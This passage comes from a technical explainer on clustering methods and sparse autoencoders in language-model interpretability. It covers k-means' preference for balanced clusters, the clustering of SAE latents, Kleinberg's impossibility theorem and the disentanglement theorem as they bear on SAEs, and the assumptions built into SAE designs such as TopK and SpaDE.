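where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the clusters, n is their sum, and c₁ and c₂ are the centroids. The product n₁n₂ is largest when the clusters are equal. For 1,010 points, it is 10,000 for a split into 1,000 and 10, and 255,025 for an even split. K-means therefore prefers the even split unless the centroids of the uneven one are more than five times as far apart.

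Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, examined how the true sizes of clusters affect the performance of k-means. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *External validation measures for K-means clustering*, call its behaviour on highly imbalanced data the uniform effect. *Exploring the uniform effect of FCM clustering* reports the same tendency in fuzzy c-means, a related method in which a point can belong partly to several clusters. It detects the effect by comparing the coefficient of variation of the cluster sizes (their standard deviation divided by their mean) before and after clustering. For example, if the true groups have 900 and 100 members and the method returns clusters of 600 and 400, the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the sizes have become more equal.

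Common measures of success can hide the problem. Purity, for example, is the share of points that belong to the largest true group in their cluster. Suppose k-means splits the group of 900 into 500 and 400, and puts the group of 100 with the 400. Purity is 90 per cent, although no cluster represents the small group. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should consider the uniform effect when choosing a measure.

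### When the preference for balance helps

K-means looks better in the worked example if 0 and 1 are two real groups of 1,000 measurements each and 10 is a typing error. Single-linkage merges the two real groups and gives the error its own cluster, while k-means keeps the groups apart and adds the error to one of them.

In *Clustering Oligarchies*, Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) study how a small set of points, which they call an oligarchy, can radically change how a method clusters all the others. Methods that always return well-separated clusters when the data contains them are vulnerable. Adding m − 1 points, far from the data and from one another, is enough to disrupt a partition into m clusters, because each added point forms its own cluster and only one is left for all the original data. Single-, complete- and average-linkage, min-diameter and k-center all have this weakness.

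K-means, k-median and k-medoids resist the influence of small sets of added points if the original data forms well-separated clusters of similar size. The added points must also lie within a limited distance, because a single sufficiently remote point can change the output of k-means. The usual k-means algorithm resists these small sets if it starts from random points, but not if it starts from points that are far apart.

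The theorem for k-means rules out a collapse into one large cluster, but it does not prove that k-means returns the same clusters after points are added. It compares the partitions found with and without the added points, and limits the share of pairs of points that are together in one partition and apart in the other. For m equal, very well-separated clusters and a tiny added set, the limit is about 2/m. Two unrelated partitions into m equal clusters also differ on only about 2/m of the pairs, since most pairs are apart in both. A collapse into one large cluster would exceed the limit because it would affect nearly every pair.

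Whether frequent data points should have more influence on the clusters depends on the purpose. The 2021 revision of *Weighted Clustering* by Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues rejects the common assumption that robustness is always desirable. Busy areas should count for more when a city places police stations, but a researcher investigating the causes of a disease may care most about a small, distinct group of patients, and average-linkage is then a better choice than k-means. Similarly, for neural networks, k-means suits a researcher who wants a compact summary of typical activations but is a poor tool for finding a rare behaviour.

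### K-means on language-model activations

When researchers cluster a model's activations, an activation's weight corresponds to how often the model produces it or a very similar one. Common tokens therefore influence k-means the most.

K-means reconstructs activations surprisingly well. In Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 centroids explains 72 to 87 per cent of the variance. Basic SAEs with the same numbers of units perform similarly. Better SAEs often exceed 90 per cent, but they need many active latents to do so. In GPT-2, 3,072 centroids explain about 87 per cent of the variance, compared with about 95 per cent for an SAE with 32 active latents.

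These figures weaken one argument for SAEs, that good reconstruction shows activations are sums of sparse features, because a method that never adds features together scores nearly as well. The figures also don't show that activations form natural clusters, since a preliminary, unchecked run on random data scored 70 to 85 per cent. Variance explained is an average over tokens, so a method can also score well while lumping rare activations together.

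Clusters can also serve directly as features. With as few as 64 clusters, bisecting k-means on activations from a middle layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives recognisable categories such as adjectives, verbs, nouns and place names. The activations were first centred and scaled to equal length, so only their directions count. Further splits, up to 2,048 clusters, divide nouns into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Several clusters contain only the word "in", with separate ones for "in" after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. A weight-sensitive method strongly favours dividing such a common word. But not every split is meaningful. The first division of the verbs, for example, puts forms of "to be" on both sides.

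In a test of cluster coherence, a language model received two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and one from different clusters, and had to identify which set belonged together. It was right about 97 per cent of the time for the k-means clusters and about 79 per cent for the latents of an SAE with 65,536 units. But the comparison favoured k-means, because each of the 64 largest clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the 20 closest to the centroid were extremely typical. An average SAE latent had about 39 candidates, so its 20 strongest included many weak activations.

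### Other ways to divide activation space

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses leader clustering, which doesn't require a preset number of clusters. The method goes through the activations one at a time. If an activation is close enough to an existing exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. To measure closeness, the method subtracts a common centre from the vectors and takes their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. It stops when a whole batch of activations produces no new region.

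Repeating an activation can't create a new region, because the copy always falls within an existing one. With a threshold of 2, the points 0, 1 and 10 give the regions {0, 1} and {10} however often each point is repeated. Frequency still has an indirect influence, because Rumbelow sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances in a sample, and because common activations are more likely to arrive early and become exemplars. The order of the data affects many regions, especially large or loosely packed ones.

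Rumbelow rejected moving centroids because they often put most of the data into a few regions. The paper tests several thresholds, which gave between 226 and 18,674 regions in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, so the user still controls granularity by setting the threshold instead of the number of clusters. It leaves other distance measures to future work.

Rumbelow used labelled texts to select the best region for each of 500 concepts, then measured how well it detected the concept in new texts. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. The best set, which had 5,796 regions, averaged 0.937, while latents selected the same way from an SAE with about 16,000 latents averaged 0.911. The two dictionaries came from different training text, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Representing each region by its founding exemplar instead of the mean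 of its members had a larger effect, lowering the score from 0.937 to 0.832.

A method can detect a concept without isolating it. Rumbelow describes a colour word whose activation combines a strong feature for the colour, a weaker one for the language of the sentence and a still weaker one for the word's grammatical role. Coarse regions separate the colours, finer ones also separate the languages, and still finer ones also separate the roles, so no region at any level represents "French" alone. With ten colours, two languages and three roles, a complete partition needs 60 regions, whereas a dictionary could use 15 directions.

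*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of factor analyzers, which allows for variation inside each region. The method describes activations as a collection of Gaussian clouds, each with a centroid and, in the paper's experiments, ten directions along which its members vary. The clouds start from k-means centroids with equal weights, but training can make the weights unequal, unlike in plain k-means. The researchers also tried other starting points.

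They trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model labelled clouds as broad, such as one for films, or narrow, such as one for the word "National", and they checked its labels against those of human annotators. In both models, the share of narrow clouds grew with the number of clouds. But even at 32,000, most of Llama's clouds were still broad, while most of Gemma's were narrow, so the number of clouds affects granularity but does not determine it alone.

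An SAE can also work much like a clustering method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with only 5 to 50 latents to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. It chooses the number of latents to match the number of reasoning mechanisms the researchers expect, so this number is assumed rather than found.

### Spectral clustering and the weekday circle

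Researchers also cluster the latents of a trained SAE, usually by comparing the directions of their atoms. Each latent then counts once, however often it is active. Frequency can still affect the clustering indirectly if the SAE has many similar latents for a common concept. Ackerman and colleagues observe that clustering methods treat near-duplicates much like repeated points.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used this approach to look for features that need more than one dimension, such as circles. An SAE could rebuild a circle from a few latents, but several would have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training instead tends to spread many latents around the circle. Neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so clustering should group the circle's latents together.

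Engels and colleagues applied spectral clustering to about 25,000 latents for GPT-2. This method groups items by their links in a network of similarities, here the angles between atoms. They set the number of clusters to 1,000 and inspected about half of the clusters. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also ranked the clusters by combining two statistical test scores for whether a feature can be split into simpler parts. The days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Combining the same two scores differently moved the months to 105th.

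They found spectral clustering impractical for Mistral 7B, whose SAE had 65,536 latents, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. This is close to single-linkage clustering with a fixed threshold. Chaining, usually a weakness of single-linkage, can help here because it can join latents on opposite sides of a circle through their neighbours. The method gave about 2,700 clusters and recovered the days and months again. They inspected roughly 2,000 of the clusters and found no other obviously interesting circles.

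When Engels and colleagues varied the settings, the number of neighbours made little difference. With a low similarity threshold, all the latents merged into one cluster, and with a high one they all separated. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between. To test whether models use the circle, they changed an activation's position on it while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B worked out problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane that clustering found in Mistral worked nearly as well as one fitted with labelled examples. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so finding a cluster does not show that a model can use it for this task.

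The choice of activations also matters. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary web text. The circle was clearest at the weekday token itself. In a late layer, its radius at later tokens was about a tenth of its radius at the weekday token, and the day became hard to identify from the activations.

### Leaving latents unclustered

Spectral clustering and k-means assign every latent to a cluster, whereas HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and can leave isolated points out as noise. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applied it to the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine similarity. HDBSCAN assigned fewer than 10 per cent of the latents to clusters in every Gemma layer, and about 35 per cent in the best GPT-2 layer.

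The remaining clusters were often easy to interpret. One contained 17 latents for compass directions, with several each for north, south, east and west. Another contained latents for days of the week and one for "yesterday", and showed a circular pattern like the one Engels and colleagues had found. In a cluster about cooking, automatic descriptions of some latents mentioned only punctuation or numbers, so the cluster was more informative than its individual latents.

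The researchers also tried k-means and agglomerative clustering, which merges clusters step by step, and reported only "mixed results". A method without a noise category would have put every discarded latent into a cluster. It is therefore unclear how much the discarded latents reflect the SAE and how much HDBSCAN's definition of a dense region.

### Latents that are active together

Latents can also be similar because they are active in the same texts. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) counted how often about 16,000 latents in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were active in the same 256-token blocks, across 50,000 documents. It then applied spectral clustering with each of five measures of co-occurrence.

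These measures treat rare latents very differently. The table applies them to two made-up pairs of latents. In the first pair, each latent is active in 1 per cent of blocks, and the two are never active in the same block. In the second, one latent is active in half of the blocks, and the other is active in 1 per cent, always alongside the first.

| Measure | What it compares | Rare pair, never together | Rare latent, always with a common one |
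|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | blocks where both are active or both inactive, out of all blocks | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Jaccard | blocks with both, out of blocks with either | 0 | 0.02 |
| Dice | twice the blocks with both, out of the sum of their separate counts | 0 | 0.04 |
| Overlap | blocks with both, out of blocks with the rarer one | 0 | 1 |
| Phi | correlation between the two being active | −0.01 | 0.10 |

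Simple matching rates two rare latents as almost identical because both are usually inactive. When a broad latent is active whenever a narrow one is, their overlap coefficient is the highest possible, but their Jaccard similarity is close to zero.

Using the phi coefficient and two clusters, Li and colleagues found two groups of latents of roughly equal size, one for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three clusters, the English group split mainly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures. The equal sizes are weaker evidence about the model, because spectral objectives such as ratio cut divide by the weight of each cluster, which discourages small ones.

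Li and colleagues also clustered the latents by the cosine similarity of their atoms. These groups matched the co-occurrence groups far better than chance, and phi gave the closest match. Phi therefore best predicts which atoms point in similar directions, but this doesn't show that its groups are correct.

In a separate experiment, they ran k-means on the differences between pairs of vectors, looking for analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". The first search, on SAE atoms, found mostly noise. In an early layer's activations, word length obscured the relations, and removing such irrelevant directions made the clusters much tighter. But the removal relied on word pairs already sorted by relation, so the improved clusters were not purely unsupervised.

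Grouping SAE latents into two clusters separates code from prose, and grouping them into a thousand can isolate the days of the week. Li and colleagues ask whether there is a right scale for studying latents, and compare this to the choice in neuroscience between studying single neurons, groups of neurons and whole brain regions.

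## Do the clustering theorems apply to sparse autoencoders?

As stated, Kleinberg's theorem does not apply to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because it concerns methods that partition data. We can still compare SAEs with each of its three requirements to see where they involve a choice of granularity. A theorem about recovering the hidden factors behind data is more relevant, although SAEs make assumptions that it does not include.

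### What blocks a direct transfer

Each SAE latent defines a group of texts on which it is active. These groups overlap, and membership comes in degrees. A text about French music might activate a "French" latent at 0.9 and a "music" latent at 2.3. Kleinberg's consistency requirement has no clear meaning here, because two texts that share one latent but differ in another are neither in the same cluster nor in different ones.

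The input also differs, since an SAE receives vectors and Kleinberg's methods receive only distances, but this is a smaller obstacle. Kleinberg notes that the theorem also holds for points in Euclidean space, where the distances determine the points' positions up to shifts, rotations and reflections. An SAE with trainable offsets can compensate for these changes by adjusting its offsets and rotating or reflecting its atoms, so its best codes depend only on the distances. This doesn't hold if researchers first scale every activation to the same length, because length depends on where the origin is.

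The theorem does apply if texts are grouped by the exact set of latents active on them, because this gives a partition. In the toy layer, the groups would be "music only", "French only" and "both". But this grouping discards the fact that the third group shares a latent with each of the others, and capturing such overlap is the reason for using a dictionary.

Some clustering theorems cover overlapping groups. In *Consistency constraints for overlapping data clustering*, Culbertson, Guralnik and colleagues (2016) require that points sharing a cluster still share one after any mapping that doesn't increase any distance. They prove that every non-trivial method of this kind lies between single-linkage and maximal linkage for some distance δ. Single-linkage joins all points connected by steps of at most δ, while maximal linkage forms the largest groups in which every pair is within δ. With points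 at 0, 1 and 2 and δ = 1, single-linkage returns {0, 1, 2}, and maximal linkage returns {0, 1} and {1, 2}. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) gives maximal linkage the same special status among overlapping methods that single-linkage has among methods that produce partitions.

This theory doesn't cover SAEs either. It treats cluster membership as all-or-nothing, whereas SAE latents activate to varying degrees. It also requires that if every two members of a set share a cluster, some cluster contains the whole set. A text about French music, another about French sport and a third about music at sports events break this rule. Each pair shares a latent ("French", "music" or "sport"), but no latent is active on all three.

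### Scale

The comparison with Kleinberg's requirements is therefore an analogy, not an extension of the theorem. Scale-invariance is the easiest requirement to carry over, because we can ask whether multiplying every activation by the same positive number changes which latents are active.

With an L1 penalty, it does. Writing the new code z as az′, the objective for one activation becomes

‖ax − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ = a² ( ‖x − Dz′‖² + (λ/a)‖z′‖₁ )

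The factor a² multiplies every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Multiplying the activations by a therefore has the same effect as dividing the penalty λ by a. The encoder can produce the rescaled codes, because multiplying its offsets by a along with the activations multiplies its codes by a. The length of the atoms must be limited, because otherwise an SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small by using longer atoms and smaller coefficients.

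Suppose an activation contains "music" at strength 2 and "jazz" at strength 0.4, along perpendicular atoms, and λ is 1. The penalty subtracts 0.5 from each strength and stops at zero, so the SAE's code is (1.5, 0) and only "music" is active. If we multiply the activation by 10, the code becomes (19.5, 3.5) and "jazz" is active too. A fixed penalty therefore builds in a length scale, which affects how detailed the description is.

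A penalty on the number of active latents has a similar effect, except that multiplying the activations by a is equivalent to dividing λ by a². A TopK SAE has no penalty, so multiplying the activations by a only multiplies the loss by a², and the best solution uses the same latents as before. Training might still find a different solution, since the size of the activations can affect optimisation.

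In practice, researchers often remove the inputs' scale before training. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes a standard recipe that scales each input to length 1.

### Richness

An SAE with m latents can report at most m features, and a TopK SAE can report at most k on a single input. If a text involves five features and k is 3, the TopK SAE must omit or combine some of them, whatever the activations look like. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have only the first limit. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* matches the number of latents to the expected number of reasoning mechanisms and uses k to cap how many can operate within one sentence.

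These limits are looser than those of k-means because latents can combine. With 20 units, k-means can distinguish 20 groups of inputs, whereas a TopK SAE with k = 3 has 1,140 possible sets of active latents, although at most 20 features can have their own latent.

### Consistency

An analogue of consistency for SAEs would require the active latents to stay the same when inputs that share a latent become more alike and inputs that share none become no more alike. K-means violates consistency, and the same kind of counterexample shows that an SAE with k = 1 whose coefficient can vary violates this analogue.

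Suppose an SAE has two latents and no offsets, and must reconstruct 110 activations of length 1. The first 100, group X, have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another. The other 10, group Y, are identical and perpendicular to all of X. With one latent for each group, the squared error is 49.5. With both latents for X, it is 59, of which 10 comes from not representing Y. The best SAE therefore has one latent for X and one for Y.

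If the activations within each half of X become almost identical while the similarity between the halves stays at 0.5, keeping one atom for each group gives an error of about 25. Using one atom for each half of X and none for Y gives an error of about 10. The best SAE therefore splits X and has no latent for Y, even though the only change was to make some inputs that shared a latent more alike.

The usual objection to consistency also applies here, because X now contains two distinct groups and it is reasonable to give each its own latent. Losing Y is harder to defend, and it happens only because there are just two latents.

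### The stopping rules compared

Kleinberg's three ways of stopping single-linkage have rough counterparts in the settings of an SAE.

| SAE setting | Similar stopping rule | What they share | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed k, as in TopK | Fixed number of clusters | Units of measurement don't matter, but many outputs are impossible | k limits the features per input, while m limits the total |
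| Fixed penalty or absolute threshold | Fixed linking distance | The number of reported units can vary, but depends on the units of measurement | The cut-off applies to the strength of a feature, not to a distance, and m is still a limit |
| Normalised activations with a fixed penalty | Linking distance relative to the largest | Units of measurement don't matter, but a change to some inputs can affect others | Scaling each input separately avoids this side effect |

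The last row depends on how researchers normalise. Suppose they divide all activations by the average length, and λ is again 1. If nine activations have length 1 and each contains "jazz" at strength 0.6, the SAE encodes "jazz" at 0.1. Adding one activation of length 11 raises the average length to 2 and lowers the strength of "jazz" to 0.3, so "jazz" disappears from all nine codes. Similarly, one remote point changed the clusters of the others under the relative stopping rule. Scaling each activation to length 1 prevents one activation from changing the codes of others, but makes a weak and a strong activation in the same direction identical.

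A more basic difference is that each stopping rule for single-linkage gives up one requirement and keeps the other two, whereas a TopK SAE can fail both richness and consistency. So nothing suggests that Kleinberg's theorem forces SAE designers to trade one requirement for another.

### SAEs as a generalisation of k-means

The mathematical link between the two families of methods is firmer. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) describes an SAE as a piecewise-affine function. The SAE divides activation space into regions, one for each set of active latents, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ReLU SAE with m latents has up to 2ᵐ regions.

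In a TopK SAE with k = 1, the active latent is the one with the largest value of w·x + b, where w is its encoder row and b its offset. K-means instead picks the nearest centroid c. Because

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(c·x − ½‖c‖²)

the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of c·x − ½‖c‖². An encoder with rows c and offsets −½‖c‖² therefore divides the space exactly as k-means does. For centroids at 1 and 4 on a line, the two values are x − 0.5 and 4x − 8, which are equal at the midpoint, 2.5.

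An SAE can also have other offsets. Raising the first one by 1.5 moves the boundary from 2.5 to 3, which enlarges the first latent's region without changing either encoder row. Budd and colleagues prove that the regions of a TopK SAE always form a power diagram, a division into nearest-centre regions with an adjustable weight for each centre. When k is larger than 1, each region's centre is the average of the encoder rows of its k active latents. Four latents with k = 2 give up to six regions, but their positions are not all independent.

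Such an SAE can reproduce k-means if its coefficient is fixed at 1. *Dictionary learning of sound speed profiles* (2016) identifies the version with a free coefficient as gain-shape vector quantisation. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* describes a way to train this version that closely follows k-means. The method assigns each input to the atom with the strongest response, then moves each atom to the direction that best fits its inputs.

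Budd and colleagues also find that if every region could have its own atoms, the most accurate piecewise-affine autoencoder would combine a clustering much like k-means with a separate PCA in each region. With a penalty λ on each active coefficient, the autoencoder keeps a local direction only if the variance along it exceeds λ. Since variance depends on the units of measurement, the fixed penalty again acts as a length scale.

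This autoencoder is more accurate than an SAE but harder to interpret. Its third coefficient could describe tense in one region and colour in another, whereas an SAE uses the same atoms everywhere. In a test on 100 points from three clusters in the plane, TopK SAEs consistently had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with one principal component per cluster.

### One active latent on visible clusters

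SAEs with k = 1 can also recover clusters that a person can see. In a small experiment on artificial points in the plane, each latent's cluster was the set of points on which it was active. Because two raw coordinates give an SAE little more than a direction, the input for each point was 100 numbers, each measuring how close the point was to one of 100 reference points from the same data.

With the correct number of latents, the SAE in a typical run separated five round clusters, or ten oval ones, almost perfectly, even though some clusters were up to four times as large as others. It at first confused several clusters in a grid of 18, but separated them with more reference points, a broader measure of closeness, and cluster labels taken from the decoder instead of the encoder. On data shaped like lollipops, it distinguished the heads from the sticks but put the boundary between them in the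 wrong place.

The SAE could not reliably find the number of clusters. With five round clusters, the reconstruction error levelled off at five latents, but there was no such signal in the other three data sets. The measure of closeness was another built-in choice, and results worsened when it was too broad or too narrow. Its width was a fraction of the spread of the reference points, so rescaling the data would change nothing, but moving one cluster far away would alter the measure for all the others. The experiment did not compare the SAE with ordinary clustering methods, so the measure of closeness may explain much of the SAE's success.

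### The disentanglement theorem

Kleinberg's theorem concerns how a method responds when distances change. A theorem from research on disentangled representations addresses the more direct question of whether the data can determine the features at all. The goal of this research is to recover, without labels, the few underlying factors assumed to generate each image, such as the shape, colour and position of an object. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates.

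Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any two or more independent, continuously distributed factors, they construct a second set that fits the data equally well:

1. Replace the value of each factor with its percentile, which gives every factor a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
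2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation.
4. Reverse the second and first steps to return to the original distributions.

The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new one depends on all the old ones. The mixing is reversible, so a process that starts from the new factors, undoes the mixing and then continues as before will produce the same images with the same frequencies.

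For example, if size and brightness are independent standard normal factors, then (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are too. A method that receives only images can't identify which pair generated them, and a representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. Rotating the factors by any angle gives another such pair, so there are infinitely many. More data does not help, because the complete distribution of images is the same for every pair.

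Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image data sets, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few coordinates and encourages them to be independent. Method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

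Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, also did not reliably identify the disentangled models. Settings that scored best with one seed did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7 per cent of trials with another seed on the same data, but in only 59.3 per cent on a different data set. Researchers therefore need labels to find the good runs, even though these methods are meant to work without them.

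### How added assumptions restore uniqueness

The theorem allows any process, however complicated, to turn factors into data. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that disentanglement is hopeless. They suggest using side information, such as pairs of images known to share a factor, the order of frames in a video, or the results of interacting with a scene. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may be biased towards the disentangled solution. But the seed mattered so much in the experiments that any such bias in the six tested methods seems to have been too weak to produce that solution reliably.

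SAEs make stronger assumptions. Their decoder is linear, and Locatello and colleagues point out that the linear version of the problem has a uniqueness result when the factors are independent and not normally distributed. SAEs also assume that most features are exactly zero on most inputs, which is incompatible with the continuous distributions in the theorem.

Sparsity can rule out a rotation. In the toy layer, rotating the "music" and "French" axes by 45 degrees, to "music plus French" and "music minus French", raises the number of active coefficients from four to five. But if coefficients can be negative, sparsity does not rule out the earlier alternative, "music" and "French music".

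Nelson and colleagues prove an impossibility result for SAEs themselves. Two SAEs with the same dictionary, reconstruction error and limit k can still activate different latents. Suppose a dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and also the sum of about 0.75 of each of the other two. Both codes use two atoms and rebuild the point, so error and sparsity give no reason to prefer one.

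The proof uses an artificial dictionary whose atoms all lie in a space of only k dimensions, so it shows that such ambiguity is possible but not that it is common. The same paper proves that the dictionary and codes are nearly unique under certain conditions on both the dictionary and the data.

Clustering theory can avoid Kleinberg's impossibility result in a similar way. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) argues that Kleinberg's requirements make sense only for data that has real clusters. If the gaps between clusters are wide enough, a version of k-means satisfies all three requirements, although by the paper's own account the gaps must be very large.

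Even if an assumption makes the answer unique, the answer can still be wrong. Hindupur and colleagues apply the lesson of the disentanglement theorem to SAEs, arguing that an SAE's inductive bias must match the structure of the activations. If the network behind the toy layer had a separate feature for French music, an SAE with two non-negative latents would still return only "music" and "French".

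## What does each sparse autoencoder design assume about the shape of a feature?

An SAE can give a feature its own latent only if the latent's activation rule suits the region of activation space where the feature occurs. With ReLU and JumpReLU, a flat boundary must separate that region from the rest of the data. With TopK, the region must differ from others in direction, and all features must require about the same number of latents. Most designs also assume that each feature is a single direction, that atoms overlap little, and that each token can be analysed on its own. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions, usually by replacing it with another.

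### The encoder as a projection

Hindupur and colleagues derive a design's assumptions from its activation function, which replaces the encoder's raw numbers with the nearest point in a set of allowed codes (an orthogonal projection). For ReLU, the allowed codes are those without negative numbers, and setting every negative number to 0 gives the nearest one. For TopK, the codes must also have at most k positive numbers, so all but the k largest are set to 0 as well.

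JumpReLU combines two such operations. It subtracts the threshold θ and applies ReLU, then adds θ back to every latent that was above the threshold. With θ = 0.5, a raw value of 0.9 becomes 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and a raw value of 0.2 becomes 0. The on-off switch that selects which latents get θ back is equivalent to projecting onto codes made only of zeros and ones.

A latent's receptive field (a term from neuroscience) is the set of inputs on which the latent is active. A latent isolates a concept only if its receptive field contains all the activations that have the concept and no others. The activation function limits the shapes that receptive fields can take, so it also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate.

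### Flat boundaries and angles

A ReLU latent is active when w·x + b is above zero, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves the boundary to where w·x + b equals θ. Both designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others.

A TopK latent is active when its raw number is among the k largest. Hindupur and colleagues analyse the version without a separate offset for each latent, so the raw numbers are the products w·x. Doubling x doubles every product and leaves their ranking unchanged, so whether a latent is active depends on the direction of x and not on its length. The latent's receptive field is therefore a union of pyramids that share a tip and widen outwards without limit. With separate offsets, length would matter too, as in the k-means comparison.

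TopK also assumes that concepts have equal dimension. A concept whose activations vary in sixty independent ways needs more latents than one whose activations vary in three, but TopK allows k latents for both. ReLU and JumpReLU can activate more latents for the higher-dimensional concept.

### Distances to prototypes

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to avoid both limitations. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a location in activation space, and the encoder uses the squared distances to these prototypes:

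z = sparsemax(−λd),  where dᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖²

Sparsemax is also a projection. Its allowed codes are lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and these can contain any number of zeros.

Suppose the prototypes are at 0, 1 and 4 on a line, and λ is 1. For an input at 0.4, sparsemax receives (−0.16, −0.36, −12.96) and returns (0.6, 0.4, 0). For an input at 4, it returns (0, 0, 1). The number of active latents therefore depends on the input. Raising λ to 10 changes the output for 0.4 to (1, 0, 0), which selects only the nearest prototype, as k-means would. Training adds a penalty that multiplies each coefficient by the squared distance between the input and that coefficient's prototype. This pulls prototypes towards the data.

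| Design | Where a latent is active | What separates concepts | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary | varies |
| TopK | in pyramids that share a tip | direction | at most k |
| SpaDE | in an area around its prototype | distance | varies |

### Tests on separate clusters

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the four designs on six round clusters in the plane, each representing a concept. The clusters are 60 degrees apart around the origin, at distances that alternate between 1 and 3. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner three, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the others.

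A latent's F1 score for a concept combines precision (the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active). A perfect match scores 1. The most selective ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. Flat boundaries explain only part of the ReLU and JumpReLU shortfall on the inner cluster, because a line that groups an inner cluster with only one outer cluster would score about 0.67.

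TopK did similarly, and fairly poorly, on both clusters, even though they differ in direction, as its design assumes. Its smallest k was 4, while the data had only two dimensions. It also reconstructed the data without identifying any cluster, by using two latents as perpendicular axes for the whole plane. So even when the data satisfy a design's assumption, training may not find the concepts.

The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with similar total variance but different dimensions (6, 14, 30, 62 and 126). TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so the 6-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. The other designs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and explained 80 per cent of the variance for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, the number of active SpaDE latents almost exactly matched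 each cluster's dimension.

The researchers then trained a two-layer language model on sentences from an artificial grammar. Its activations cluster by part of speech, and the clusters differ in dimension. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to reduce the error below 5 per cent. The best SpaDE latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The researchers tuned the other designs on this data but took SpaDE's settings from the synthetic clusters, so SpaDE had no tuning advantage.

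The last test used activations from DINOv2, an image model, on photographs from ten classes. With 200 latents per SAE, SpaDE had the most selective latents for every class, and scored 1 for tench (a fish), English springer spaniels, French horns and gas pumps. Only certain pairs of latents in SpaDE were active together across classes, whereas this was widespread in the other three designs.

### What SpaDE assumes

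In all four tests, the concepts are mutually exclusive. Each point belongs to one cluster, each word has one part of speech, and each image has one class. Such data suits a distance-based method. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ when concepts overlap.

In the toy layer, "music" is at (1,0), "French" is at (0,1) and both together are at (1,1). SpaDE can place a prototype on each point and activate one at a time, which makes both the error and the penalty zero. It then has a separate latent for French music, just as k-means has a separate cluster. SpaDE can also describe the points additively. With atoms at (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2), the point (1,1) is half of the second plus half of the third. Hindupur and colleagues prove that any standard sparse code can be rewritten like this, after rescaling the data and adding an atom at the origin. But prototypes at these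 positions are some distance from the inputs, so the penalty is lower with the three separate prototypes.

SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and makes it easier to represent a combination of concepts as its own concept. Hindupur and colleagues warn that too much sparsity can produce latents for special cases. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting an SAE's design to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

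### When one latent is enough

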